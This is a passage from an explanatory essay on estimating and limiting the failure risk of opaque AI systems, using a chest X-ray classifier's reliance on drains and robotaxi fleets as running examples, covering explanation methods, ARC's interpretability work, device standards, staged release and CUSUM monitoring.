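
| | Drain visible | No drain |
|---|---|---|
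| Collapse visible | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| No collapse | 0.7 | 0.1 |

Adding the drain raises the score by 0.6 whether or not the collapse is visible, and adding the collapse raises it by 0.2. With the image containing neither as the baseline, SHAP would attribute 0.6 of the original score to the drain and 0.2 to the collapse, which would reveal the model's use of the drain as a cue. When a feature's effect depends on which others are already present, SHAP averages over every order of adding them. But an X-ray consists of pixels, so someone has to decide which of them make up the drain.

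Saliency maps need no such labels, but they show only which parts of an image influence the model's output. Hatherley and colleagues quote the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's complaint that the maps explain nothing "except where the network is looking". The tip of a chest drain often lies in the same pocket of air that shows the lung has collapsed, so a highlight there could mean the model is using either the drain or the air. The maps are more useful when the shortcut lies away from the disease. When DeGrave and colleagues used them on COVID-19 detectors, the maps often highlighted the markers for left and right at the edges of the X-rays.

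Planting errors in a model is a stricter test of explanations, because the researchers know what the explanations should reveal. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Julius Adebayo and colleagues trained networks to rely on artificial cues and tested three types of explanation. The explanations were ineffective when the user didn't know which cue to look for, especially if the cue was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Some also pointed to a cue that the network did not use. Hatherley and colleagues cite another study, in which explanations looked reassuring even for untrained models.

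Both kinds of error limit what an assessor can conclude from an explanation that shows nothing wrong. As an invented example, say that 20% of classifiers rely on drains, and that a method reveals this in 60% of them but also wrongly points to the drain in 30% of the others. If it doesn't point to the drain, the probability that the classifier relies on drains falls from 20% to

(0.2 × 0.4) / (0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.7) = 12.5%.

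If a classifier that relies on drains would miss 36.3% of collapsed lungs in the emergency department and one that does not would miss 10.4%, the expected miss rate falls only from 15.6% to 13.6%.

An explanation can also be accurate on average but wrong about the cases that matter. If it reproduces 95% of a network's answers and the network is wrong about 3% of images, all of the network's mistakes could be among the 5% of answers that the explanation doesn't reproduce.

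Explanations may still help the doctors who use a system. Hatherley and colleagues report an experiment by Julian Senoner and colleagues, in which radiologists were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions when the AI's output came with a saliency map. With the map, they were more likely to follow the AI when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong. But in other experiments, Mor Vered and colleagues found that explanations sometimes made people rely too much on automated advice, and Malin Eiband and colleagues found that explanations with no content led to about as much trust as real ones.

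These effects change the share of the system's misses that doctors catch, but not the system's own miss rate. An assessor can measure the change by having doctors read images with and without the maps. The benefit counts in a risk estimate even if the maps misrepresent the mechanism, but a gain measured at one hospital doesn't show what the network will do at another. In an experiment by Xinru Wang and Ming Yin that is more relevant to that question, explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change when its input changed.

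### Models that people can read

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), Rudin argues that the weaknesses of explanations are a reason to build models that people can follow from the start, such as short lists of rules or scores that add up a few points. She points out that an explanation that matched the original model completely would make that model unnecessary. She also disputes the common belief that interpretable models must be less accurate.

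Even if a readable model does worse on the test, it may do better elsewhere. Compare the classifier that relies on drains with a readable model that misses 12% of collapsed lungs whether or not there is a drain. The classifier wins in the test, with 10.4%. If a share d of collapsed lungs have a drain, the two are equally good when

3% × d + 40% × (1 − d) = 12%,

which gives d = 76%. In a hospital where fewer than 76% have one, the readable model misses fewer. A buyer who compared only the test results would choose the wrong model for the emergency department.

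A readable model can still be a poor one, as Epic's first sepsis model showed. But if Epic had published the formula, hospitals could have noticed before installing the model that it used antibiotic orders.

Images are harder to handle this way. A points system might give three points for a visible lung edge and one for breathlessness, but a program has to find the lung edge first. If a neural network does that, an assessor can read the formula but can't see how the network produced its most important input. Rudin's group has built image networks that compare parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures. An assessor might notice that such a network matches a tube in the new picture with a tube in a training picture, but still can't tell from the matched pictures which details made the network treat them as similar.

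### Reading the network itself

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what a trained network's internal calculations do. Most researchers in this field aim to partly understand very large networks. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, has instead tried to understand tiny ones completely. ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 weights, trained on simple tasks such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list.

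The simplest network that ARC describes in detail has 10 weights and receives two numbers, x₀ and x₁, so the second-largest is just the smaller one. The researchers worked out from the weights that the network's decision depends on the sign of

a₀x₀ − a₁x₁,

where a₀ and a₁ are positive and change according to which units are active. If the two were always equal, the network would never be wrong. In most regions they differ, but in a way that still gives the right answer. In two regions they are nearly equal, to within about 1 part in 2,048. There the boundary between the network's two answers is slightly tilted from the line x₀ = x₁, and the network is wrong between them. The two thin wedges together take up

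1 / (2π × 2,048) ≈ 1 / 13,000

of all directions. The inputs follow a bell curve that favours no direction, so this is also the error rate, and it agrees closely with the measured one. Estimating such a rate by sampling to within 20% would require about 96 errors, or 1.2 million runs.

The calculation also shows that errors happen only when the two numbers are almost equal, so an assessor could predict the error rate for any other mix of inputs, as with the chest drain. The researchers even used it to build a version by hand that makes no errors.

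This success did not extend to slightly larger networks. For a network with 32 weights and three input numbers, the researchers used approximate symmetries to shorten the calculation, and their estimate was about as efficient as sampling. For one with 432 weights and ten input numbers, they worked out what a few units do. One computes roughly the largest number so far, excluding the latest. But most of the 16 units are densely connected to one another, and small errors in the approximate descriptions add up. The network is right 95.3% of the time, and nobody at ARC could derive that figure from the weights as efficiently as by running the network. ARC would regard doing so as a major breakthrough.

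Partial knowledge can be useful even when it doesn't provide a failure rate. The researchers understood enough about the 432-weight network to design by hand a larger one that is right 99% of the time. An engineer who found a unit that responds to chest drains would know to test the system on patients without drains, but would still have to count the misses to estimate the failure rate.

### From an explanation to a proof

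*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes compact proofs, which use an explanation of how a network works to guarantee a minimum accuracy. Researchers write a program that takes the network's weights and the explanation, and calculates a lower bound on the network's accuracy for a given distribution of inputs. A wrong explanation can weaken the bound or slow the calculation, but it can't make the guarantee false.

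Even without an explanation, the program can run the network on every possible input. For a network that finds the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63, that takes 64⁴ runs, or about 17 million. If the researchers can prove that the order of the numbers makes no difference, the program needs only about 770,000 runs, one for each combination. There are far too many possible X-ray images to check this way, so any proof would have to rely on an explanation.

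In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross and colleagues wrote proofs that guarantee a minimum accuracy for small transformers, the type of network behind language models. Each transformer had a single layer and found the largest number in a list. The team wrote proofs using different amounts of understanding and found preliminary evidence that more understanding makes a proof shorter. They also measured how faithful an explanation was by how close the guaranteed accuracy came to the real accuracy. However, they could not greatly shorten the proof for one main part of the network, and the proofs did not lead to new insights about how it worked.

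The main obstacle was small errors without any pattern. An explanation never describes a network exactly, and a proof has to hold even if the leftover errors combine in the worst possible way. Suppose an explanation has ten parts that each get the score wrong by 0.1 in either direction. In the worst case the total error is 1.0, so the proof can't establish that an answer is correct if the right option leads by only 0.5. But if each error is equally likely to go either way, independently of the others, the errors will cancel that lead only 5% of the time. Gross and colleagues suggest that researchers might do better to estimate the typical case than to prove the worst one.

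### Estimates that assume independence

A heuristic argument is a calculation of that kind. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) starts from a rule that mathematicians use informally. If nothing is known about how two events are related, they treat the events as independent and multiply their probabilities. Near 10,000, about 1 number in 9.2 is prime, so the estimated chance that a number x and the number x + 2 are both prime is about 1 in 85. Correcting for known links between the two numbers, such as both being odd or both being even, raises the estimate by about 30%.

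The same rule gives 1 in 85 for x and x + 1, but one of those two is always even, so above 2 they are never both prime. Someone who overlooked this would get a completely wrong estimate, and nothing in the calculation would reveal the error. Christiano and colleagues stress that the probabilities from a heuristic argument account for chance but not for the possibility that someone later notices a connection.

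ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives an example of what this could do for rare failures. If a failure requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of 1 in a million, its probability is

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸.

Finding the failure by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs, while measuring the three conditions separately takes about 3 million. The estimate then multiplies their probabilities, as an AND gate in a fault tree does, which assumes that the conditions are independent. If a shared cause produces all three with a probability of 1 in 100 million, the true probability of failure is 10 billion times higher than the estimate. An engineer can look for a shared cause in a diagram of the brakes, but researchers studying a network would have to find both the conditions and their connections from the weights.

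ARC's main results so far concern networks with random weights, as they are before training. The method follows the inputs' probability distribution through the network instead of running individual inputs. A unit that replaces negative numbers with zero, for example, and whose input follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, has an average output of

μ × Φ(μ/σ) + σ × φ(μ/σ),

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below a given value and φ is the curve's height there. With μ = 0 and σ = 1, this is 0.399. Averaging 10,000 random inputs would give the same number with a typical error of about 0.006.

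After such a unit, the distribution is no longer an exact bell curve, and the units' outputs are related. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) therefore tracks quantities called cumulants. First-order cumulants are averages, second-order ones describe how much two units vary together, and higher-order ones describe departures from a bell curve. If a layer has n units and the method tracks cumulants up to order K, its squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/nᴷ, so it works best on wide networks.

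The table compares these results with those for ARC's trained networks. The untrained networks all have 256 units per layer.

| Network | Weights | Estimate from the weights compared with sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Trained, two numbers | 10 | Much more efficient |
| Trained, three numbers | 32 | About equal |
| Trained, ten numbers | 432 | No competitive estimate |
| Untrained, 2 hidden layers | 197,000 | Squared error about 1,000 times lower |
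| Untrained, 4 hidden layers | 328,000 | Squared error about 10 to 100 times lower |
| Untrained, 8 hidden layers | 590,000 | Worse once the method tracks fourth-order cumulants |

The advantage was largest for rare events. Wu and colleagues estimated how often an output of an untrained network would exceed a high threshold, using about as much computation as 5,695 runs of the network. With that many runs, sampling is worse than guessing zero for events rarer than 1 in 5,695. The new method had a typical error below 30% for events with a probability of about 1 in 570,000, and it still did better than the alternatives at about 1 in 57 million.

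A hospital can't use this method yet. Its accuracy depends on the weights having no pattern, and training creates patterns. The method also needs a formula for the distribution of inputs, and nobody has one for X-rays or street scenes. *Low probability estimation*, a talk about Wu and Hilton's experiment, reports that on small trained language models, methods that use a network's internals beat plain sampling but not importance sampling. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares its result to the "base case" of a proof by induction, in which the next step is to update the explanation as training changes the weights. In 2025 ARC made partial progress on networks with one wide hidden layer in which only the last set of weights is trained.

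Rare failures raise a further problem, because researchers usually identify a network's internal features from ordinary data. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) warns that researchers may learn little about a catastrophe from features chosen because they describe typical behaviour. An analysis based on ordinary driving would probably not include a feature for people carrying mirrors, so it could miss them for the same reason that a test does. ARC has proposed calculating the features from a mathematical description of the inputs instead, but hasn't settled how to make the calculation focus on rare failures.

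In 2026 ARC launched a public contest to improve its estimates for untrained networks with eight hidden layers. One entry, *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026), scored 4.2 times better than the sampling reference, partly because it used less computation. Its squared error was 2.7 times lower. The entry ran every network on the same carefully spaced set of inputs, chosen without looking at the weights, so at least some of the gain came from better test points rather than from understanding the networks.

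ARC conjectures that for any network, an estimate based on a suitable explanation can be at least as accurate as one based on sampling with the same amount of computation. If that is true and the explanations can be found, the approach could eventually work for an X-ray classifier. In *Returning to ARC*, ARC's executive director gives the organisation about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. According to the essay, anyone who wants to know how often OpenAI's GPT-5.6 solves simple mathematics problems currently has to run the model and count its correct answers.

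### Whether medicine needs to understand its tools

The philosopher Alex John London would judge medical AI by its tested accuracy, even if nobody understands how it works, and limit it to the tasks on which people have tested it. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), he points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before anyone knew how it worked, and that nobody fully understands how lithium treats bipolar disorder. Doctors have also often made mistakes by relying on theories about mechanisms, while a careful trial shows whether a treatment works even if the theory behind it is wrong.

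This argument shows that estimating a system's average failure rate in a given population does not require understanding the system. But the estimate applies only to that population. In the opening example, 10.4% is correct for the test hospital but a very poor prediction for the emergency department.

A common reply to London is that the results of drug trials carry over to new places better than the results of AI tests do. A tablet contains the same molecule everywhere and human bodies have much in common, whereas an X-ray classifier may receive images from a different scanner, and its maker may replace it with a retrained version. The difference is partly one of degree, since drug trials often leave out children or very old patients, and their results may not hold for those groups either.

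The comparison with lithium also leaves out how much doctors do know about it. They can't fully explain its effect on mood, but they know that the kidneys remove it from the blood. With regular doses, its average level in the blood settles at

dose per hour / volume of blood cleared per hour.

If a patient's kidneys clear the drug half as fast, its level in the blood doubles, and since the gap between a helpful and a poisonous level is small, the usual dose may be dangerous. Doctors can predict this without waiting for a trial in patients with kidney disease. The drain cue is the same sort of knowledge. It explains little about how the classifier works, but an assessor can use it to identify who is at risk and how large the risk is. For most opaque systems, assessors have no such fact.

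Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* that current explanation methods are too unreliable to justify individual decisions, and that hospitals should rely on thorough validation in the populations where they will use a system. The experiments with planted errors support the first claim, and an assessor shouldn't lower a risk estimate much just because a saliency map looks sensible. Their recommendation works only where validation is possible. A hospital can test a classifier on its own patients before relying on it, but a robotaxi company can't validate its software on a rare event it hasn't thought of.

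Hatherley and colleagues defend explanations by arguing that people rely on equally imperfect ones from each other. A radiologist's account of a diagnosis may not describe what happened in their brain, but their colleagues still find it useful. Hatherley and colleagues also argue that explanations can help doctors justify their decisions, especially together with information about how a system was built and tested. But a reasonable justification doesn't necessarily change the probability of harm. Their best evidence about risk is the gain of 4.7 percentage points, which comes from the kind of outcome test that London favours.

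Much of the dispute is about how doctors should treat a system's output rather than about risk. Hatherley and colleagues cite three problems that Maya Krishnan distinguishes: whether a doctor who can't follow a system's reasoning is justified in accepting its output, whether anyone can detect bias or a spurious cue in the system, and how a doctor should settle a disagreement with it. Detecting a spurious cue bears directly on the failure rate. The other two problems affect that rate only through what doctors do, such as how often they overrule a wrong score.

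Wood and Rebera argue that people with good judgment can use opaque systems responsibly. In one example, software flags an unarmed man as a threat, and a guard who checks the video sees the mistake. This works only if the person checking can recognise the error, which a radiologist often can't do with a small collapsed lung. Wood and Rebera also concede that when a system acts on its own, opacity may make it impossible to set suitable limits on its use, because nobody knows which mistakes to guard against. A hospital that knows about the chest drain can set such a limit, for instance that a low score must never delay the reading of an X-ray without a drain.

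An explanation of a network that improves a risk estimate may be of no use to a patient. ARC expects that a full explanation could be as long as the network itself and just as incomprehensible to people, so that only a program could turn it into a failure rate. A hospital with such an explanation could tell patients accurately how likely the classifier is to miss a collapsed lung, but still be unable to tell any of them why it gave their X-ray a low score.

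## Deciding on release and control when the estimate is uncertain

A hospital has to decide whether to use an X-ray classifier even though nobody can yet turn an explanation of the classifier into a failure rate. The hospital may have only a wide interval for the failure rate, or no estimate at all for some failures. Standards and laws for medical devices and cars give some guidance for such cases. The hospital can also use controls that limit the harm if the estimate is too low, and most of these don't require any knowledge of the network.

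### What medical standards require

ISO 14971 (ISO, 2019) requires manufacturers to estimate the risk from every hazardous situation they identify. If nobody can estimate the probability of harm, "the possible consequences shall be listed", and the manufacturer uses that list to decide what to control. The clause doesn't require anyone to treat the harm as certain or to withhold the product. The standard also sets no acceptable level of risk, because devices and cultures vary too much for one level to suit them all.

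Bureau of Indian Standards' *Medical Devices — Guidance on the Application of ISO 14971* (2023), which reproduces the companion guidance ISO/TR 24971 unchanged, gives software failure as an example of an event whose probability is hard to estimate. If no estimate is possible, the manufacturer has to judge the risk "on the basis of the severity of harm alone". But a manufacturer with a doubtful estimate can give a wide range, or show that the probability is no higher than some value, as the rule of three does. If only P1 or P2 is unknown, the manufacturer can set it to 1. The guidance also recommends expert judgment over a very uncertain number.

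A rough estimate is often good enough. One example scale in the guidance has five probability bands, most spanning a factor of ten. The X-ray classifier injures an estimated 25 patients per million X-rays, with a range of 12 to 44. That whole range falls in the "occasional" band, from 10 to 100 per million. If the classifier missed every collapsed lung, the estimate would be 250 per million, one band higher. More testing would change the band only if it showed a miss rate below 4% or above 40%.

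In the 2015 version of IEC 62304, the standard for medical software, the assumption that software always fails applies only to choosing a safety class. Many manufacturers believe they must apply it more broadly because the 2006 edition put the probability of a malfunction at 100%. The Johner Institute, a German consultancy, quotes a standards committee member who explains that this figure was also only meant for choosing a safety class.

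IEC's *Medical device software* (2015) bases the safety class on the worst harm the software could contribute to, after accounting for controls outside the software. If a patient at the back of the queue could die, the X-ray classifier belongs in class C, which has the strictest requirements. A hospital rule that a radiologist must read every X-ray within an hour might lower the class, but improving the network would not, because the classification assumes that the network fails.

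BSI's *Guidance on the application of ISO 14971 to medical device software* advises judging most software risks by severity alone. The Johner Institute disagrees, and suggests assuming that well-written, thoroughly tested software fails in no more than 1 in 100 uses. That figure depends on tests that run nearly every line of code. Processing a single X-ray runs nearly every line of a neural network's code, so such a test reveals almost nothing about which images the network gets wrong.

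The 2015 version of IEC 62304 is still current, and the Johner Institute expects that the second edition may not appear until 2029. In June, ISO (2026) published guidance on machine learning that excludes language models and other generative AI. NSF's *Medical device manufacturers working with machine learning finally have an ISO-level companion* (2026) notes that the guidance adds no requirements to ISO 14971. ISO's final draft advises manufacturers to set a system's acceptance criteria before testing it, so that the results can't influence the criteria.

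### Device law in the United States and the EU

In the United States, a manufacturer can get the FDA's permission in advance for changes to an AI device by submitting a predetermined change control plan. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes, explains how it will make and test them, and assesses their risks. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can release those changes without a new submission. The FDA's final guidance on these plans is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

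A plan for the X-ray classifier might allow retraining as long as the new network misses no more than 10% of collapsed lungs without a drain. Nobody can deduce what retraining has changed in an opaque network, so a test with a fixed pass mark is a sensible check. But the manufacturer can't keep retraining until a network passes, because one could pass by chance. Suppose it trains 20 networks that each really miss 12% of these cases, and tests each on 100 new ones. There is a 53% chance that at least one network will miss six or fewer, which is half its true rate or less.

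The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, covers AI devices more broadly. Al-Faruque (2025), in *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices*, describes it as an approach to risk over a product's whole life. The FDA put the final version on its B-list of guidance it intends to publish if resources permit.

The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, requires manufacturers to reduce risks as far as possible without worsening the balance of benefit and risk. It classifies diagnostic software mainly by the harm a wrong decision could cause, not by how likely that harm is. Atmaca and colleagues note a lack of guidance on how to keep validating algorithms that change in use.

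Article 9 of the EU's AI Act requires a risk management system for high-risk AI, which includes most diagnostic software. Providers have to estimate the foreseeable risks and test their systems against metrics and probability thresholds set beforehand. The article sets no thresholds itself and gives no procedure for cases where a probability is unknown. As adopted in 2024, the Act applies these duties to medical devices from August 2, 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing that date to August 2, 2028 at the latest. In December 2025 it proposed moving medical devices to a group of products, which already includes cars, to which Article 9 does not apply directly.

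### Rules for automated driving

| Rule | Status | How it deals with uncertain risk |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | Standard since 2022 | The maker sets an acceptable risk and a test target for unknown scenarios |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published in December 2024 | The maker argues, with evidence, that each learned component is safe enough |
| UL 4600 | Third edition, 2023 | The maker writes a safety case for the whole vehicle and tracks indicators that would show it to be wrong |
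| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | In force since 2022 | Authorities approve the vehicle type, with one death per 10 million hours as a suggested target |
| UN global regulation on automated driving | A working party approved the draft in January 2026 and sent it on for a vote planned for June | Authorities audit the company's safety management and safety case, and the company monitors its cars in use |
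| NHTSA's crash reporting order | In force since 2021, amended in June 2025 | Companies report crashes after release |

In the United States, no federal agency has to approve driving software before release. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, and NHTSA can investigate or seek a recall afterwards. The federal system therefore depends heavily on noticing failures after they happen. Some states, including California, also require permits.

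### A threshold, a safety case or the worst credible harm

A numerical threshold is the simplest way to decide, but for rare harms it is often impossible to show that a system meets it. The EU's suggested target is one death per 10 million hours. At an average of 25 miles per hour, Waymo's 271.3 million miles would be about 10.9 million hours. With two deaths, the interval for its rate runs from 0.2 to 6.6 deaths per 10 million hours, so even this many miles are too few to tell whether Waymo meets the target.

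The assessor also has to choose whether to compare the threshold with the estimate or with the unfavourable end of the interval. The X-ray classifier's estimate of 25 injured patients per million is below a limit of 30, but the upper end of its interval, 44, is above it. Using the upper end protects patients better, but it also rejects many good systems that have had too little testing.

A safety case can combine evidence that can't be reduced to a single number. A robotaxi company might claim that its cars are safe enough around pedestrians, and support the claim with closed-track tests, simulations, crash counts and the record of a separate braking system. A reviewer can challenge each step of the argument. But the people who write the case usually want it to succeed. After a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire and crashed in 2006, killing all 14 people on board, an official review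 found that its safety case had left about 40% of the identified hazards open. The UL 4600 standard is meant to counter this bias with independent assessment and with indicators that can disprove a claim after release.

A precautionary approach requires controls against the worst credible harm, however unlikely it seems. This suits an opaque system whose failures could reach thousands of people at once, because an assessor may be able to describe the worst outcome without estimating its probability. But precaution also harms people if it delays something safer than what they use now. By Waymo's own comparison, its cars were in 3 serious crashes over 271.3 million miles, and human drivers would have been in about 58 if a ban had left those miles to them.

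The three approaches work best for different parts of the risk. A threshold suits common failures, which an assessor can count. Precaution suits fleet-wide failures, where a limit on the number of cars can cap the damage. A safety case can explain why the remaining risk is acceptable, but if it contains no numbers for the common failures, a reviewer should ask why.

### How Waymo and an eye-screening company decided

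*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (2025), by Francesca Favarò and colleagues, describes how Waymo approves software releases. The criteria include cybersecurity, collision avoidance, the collision rate predicted by simulation and compliance with traffic rules. Company committees review the evidence and decide whether to approve the release. Waymo has not published the pass marks, so outsiders can judge the method but not how strict it is.

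For collision avoidance, Waymo compares its software with a model of a sober human driver who always watches the road. In simulations of real fatal crashes in Arizona, the model avoided 62.5% of the crashes in which another road user started the conflict, and Waymo's software avoided 75%. The model is a stricter benchmark than the average driver, but the comparison covers only the kinds of conflict included in the test. Waymo's August 2025 release went through the company's approval process but drove past school buses.

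The FDA relied more on fixed thresholds when it authorised IDx-DR in 2018. The system checks photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes and gives a result without a doctor interpreting the images. In the trial, Michael Abràmoff and colleagues compared it with expert readings for 819 patients, 198 of whom had the eye disease. They had set targets of 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity, the share of patients without the eye disease whom the system correctly clears. Its sensitivity was 87.2% and its specificity was 90.7%.

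The interval for sensitivity ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the trial did not rule out a true value below 85%. Ruling that out would have taken about 890 patients with the disease, even if the true value was exactly the 87.2% measured in the trial. The FDA could accept this uncertainty partly because of controls around the system. The system may be used only on adults with diabetes who have no earlier diagnosis of this eye disease, it flags poor-quality photographs so that they can be retaken, and patients with a negative result should return in 12 months.

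The repeat examination may catch disease that the first one missed. If misses were independent from year to year, the system would miss 12.8% × 12.8%, or 1.6%, of patients twice, but if it misses the same patients each time, the figure stays at 12.8% unless the disease becomes easier to see.

### Probabilities built from guesses

Probabilistic risk assessment combines fault trees with event trees, which start from one fault and follow what could happen next. Engineers have used it for nuclear plants and spacecraft. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) proposes a version for general-purpose AI. An assessor traces a path from a feature of the system to a harm, estimates the harm's probability and severity in broad bands such as powers of ten, and records the evidence and assumptions behind each estimate.

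They argue that current assessments often test a few selected risks and leave their assumptions unstated. With written estimates, two experts can find exactly where they disagree. An assessor can also compare very different risks on one scale and see which unknown matters most. In the earlier example, the share of missed patients who come to harm mattered far more than the miss rate.

The main objection is that the inputs are guesses, and multiplying guesses makes the result more uncertain. Suppose a path to serious harm has three steps, with these estimated probabilities:

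- The triggering condition arises in 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 uses.
- The system then fails 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 times.
- The failure then causes serious harm at least 1 in 10 times, and perhaps every time.

The combined probability lies between 1 in a million and 1 in 1,000, which means between 1 and 1,000 people harmed a year if the system is used a million times a year. The hospital can use this range to decide if it would accept 5,000 people harmed a year, but not if it would accept only 50. The true figure could also lie outside the range, because nobody has tested the guesses behind it.

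Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks can't be split into parts with known failure rates, and that data on past failures are scarce. They therefore use broad bands and record the uncertainty. This makes the guesses easier to check, but a path that nobody has listed still counts as zero in the total.

Replacing an uncertain probability with a word such as "occasional" doesn't solve the problem, because the word is also a guess about frequency. Multiplying ranks can add another problem. If severity and probability are each ranked from 1 to 5, a fatal harm with the lowest probability scores 5, the same as brief discomfort with the highest probability. For an opaque system, probabilistic assessment is therefore more useful for deciding what to measure next than for showing that a release is safe.

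### Controls that don't require understanding the network

A company can limit a system to conditions for which it has enough test data. Suppose robotaxis drive 5% of their miles in heavy rain, where they crash ten times as often per mile as they do elsewhere. Their average crash rate is then 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 10 = 1.45 times the rate on other miles. Parking the cars in heavy rain brings the average down to that rate. If the cars fail to recognise a tenth of the heavy-rain miles and keep driving, the average is still only about 1.05 times the rate on other miles. But the company can only do this if it knows that heavy rain is a problem.

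A separate fallback system can catch some failures with unknown causes. A simple radar system could brake for any large object ahead, whether or not the main network has recognised it. If the network misses 1 in 10,000 pedestrians and the radar system misses 1 in 100, both miss 1 in a million, provided their failures are independent. If the radar system instead misses 1 in 5 of the pedestrians that the network misses, both miss 1 in 50,000, which is 20 times as many.

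The company should therefore test the fallback on cases that the network got wrong. If the fallback catches all of 50 such cases, its miss rate could still be as high as 6%, by the rule of three. The fallback also has to avoid braking unnecessarily. In a fleet that drives two million miles a week, one false alarm per 10,000 miles would mean 200 sudden stops weekly.

Human review works only if the reviewer has enough time and information to notice a mistake. A radiologist can look at an X-ray again, though people who have seen a wrong suggestion often follow it. A remote assistant can't prevent a robotaxi travelling at 30 miles per hour from hitting someone who steps out 13 metres ahead, because the car covers that distance in about a second. Reviewers also miss confident errors if the system sends them only the cases where its confidence is low.

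Other controls limit the severity of a failure, whatever its cause. In the earlier example, a car travelling at 30 miles per hour had 6.5 metres left for braking and hit a pedestrian at 21 miles per hour. At 20 miles per hour, it would have braked to a stop in less than 6 metres and avoided the collision. A hospital can limit how long any X-ray waits, however low its score. If the risk of injury is proportional to the wait, cutting the longest wait from eight hours to two reduces the harm from a miss at the back of the queue by three quarters.

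Being able to withdraw a system limits how long a failure continues. Waymo's fleet drove about 16 million miles in the eight weeks between the first known school bus incident and the day the company finished the update. Going back to the previous release might have been quicker, but it would have undone any other improvements in the new one. Stopping every car at once can also be dangerous, as the outage in Wuhan showed, so a company needs a way to bring its cars to a safe place.

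### A staged release with a cap at each stage

In a staged release, the company increases the use of a system only as evidence accumulates. It can set the size of each stage so that the expected harm stays within a budget even if the true failure rate is as high as the current upper bound:

miles in next stage = harm budget / upper bound on failure rate.

Suppose a robotaxi company has driven 3 million miles with a supervisor in the car, with no serious crashes and none that the supervisor had to prevent. By the rule of three, the serious crash rate is below 3 / 3 million, or 1 per million miles. If the company accepts at most one expected serious crash per stage, the first driverless stage can cover 1 million miles. If that stage has no serious crashes, the company has 4 million miles of evidence, the upper bound falls to 0.75 per million miles, and the next stage can be longer.

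| Stage | Crash-free miles so far | Upper bound per million miles | Miles allowed in this stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 million | 1.00 | 1.0 million |
| 2 | 4.0 million | 0.75 | 1.3 million |
| 3 | 5.3 million | 0.56 | 1.8 million |
| 4 | 7.1 million | 0.42 | 2.4 million |
| 5 | 9.5 million | 0.32 | 3.2 million |
| 6 | 12.6 million | 0.24 | 4.2 million |
| After stage 6 | 16.9 million | 0.18 | 5.6 million |

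After six stages and 13.9 million driverless miles, the upper bound on the serious-crash rate is below Waymo's human benchmark of 0.21 per million miles. A fleet with Waymo's past rate would have an 86% chance of driving that far without a serious crash, compared with 5% for a fleet no better than human drivers.

A crash slows the release down automatically. If one serious crash happens in stage 4, the company's record at the end of that stage is one crash in 9.5 million miles. The 95% upper bound for a count of one is 4.74, so the bound on the rate is 4.74 / 9.5 million, or 0.50 per million miles. The next stage shrinks from 3.2 million miles to 2.0 million. The company should also investigate the crash, since the formula gives the same bound whether the cause was a freak accident or a basic flaw.

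The calculation assumes that the software and the driving conditions stay the same. At 17 million miles a month, Waymo could complete all six stages in under a month. A company with 100 cars that each drive 200 miles a day would need nearly two years, and would probably have replaced its software many times by then. Using evidence from earlier versions would make the bound less reliable, but starting again after every update might prevent the fleet from ever growing.

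The budget limits only the expected harm, so the company also needs a limit on how many cars can fail together. If it sends an update to 30 of its 3,000 cars first, a fault that stops every updated car will stop only 30. It should then wait until those cars have driven on a busy evening, in bad weather and in whatever other conditions might trigger a shared fault before updating the rest.

A hospital can begin with a silent trial, in which the classifier scores X-rays but nobody sees the scores. This exposes no patient to a wrong score, and the hospital can compare the scores with later diagnoses. The trial doesn't show how radiologists will respond to the scores, so the next stage might be using the classifier in one department, with a short maximum wait for each X-ray.

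### Monitoring with cumulative sums

After release, someone has to notice if the failure rate rises. Comparing each week with the last is a poor method, because random variation hides small changes. The statistician E. S. Page proposed a better one in 1954, the cumulative sum or CUSUM, which adds up small excesses until they become convincing:

S*ₜ* = max(0, S*ₜ*₋₁ + x*ₜ* − k).

Here x*ₜ* is the number of failures in week t, k is an allowance for ordinary failures, and S is the running total. S can't fall below zero, so a long good period can't hide a later rise. The monitor raises an alarm when S reaches a level h. To detect a rise from an average of λ₀ failures a week to λ₁, the best allowance is

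k = (λ₁ − λ₀) / ln(λ₁ / λ₀).

Waymo has about 2.5 injury crashes a week. A monitor designed to detect a doubling to 5 uses k = 2.5 / ln 2, or about 3.6. Suppose the next five weeks bring 3, 5, 6, 4 and 7 crashes. S is then 0, 1.4, 3.8, 4.2 and 7.6, so with h = 7 the monitor raises an alarm in the fifth week. If the fleet grows, k has to grow in proportion to the miles driven.

A higher alarm level means fewer false alarms but a longer delay. For a doubling, the average time between false alarms is at least 2*ʰ* weeks, and usually much longer. The delays in the table are approximate.

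| Alarm level h | Average time between false alarms | Average delay after a doubling | Extra injury crashes before the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
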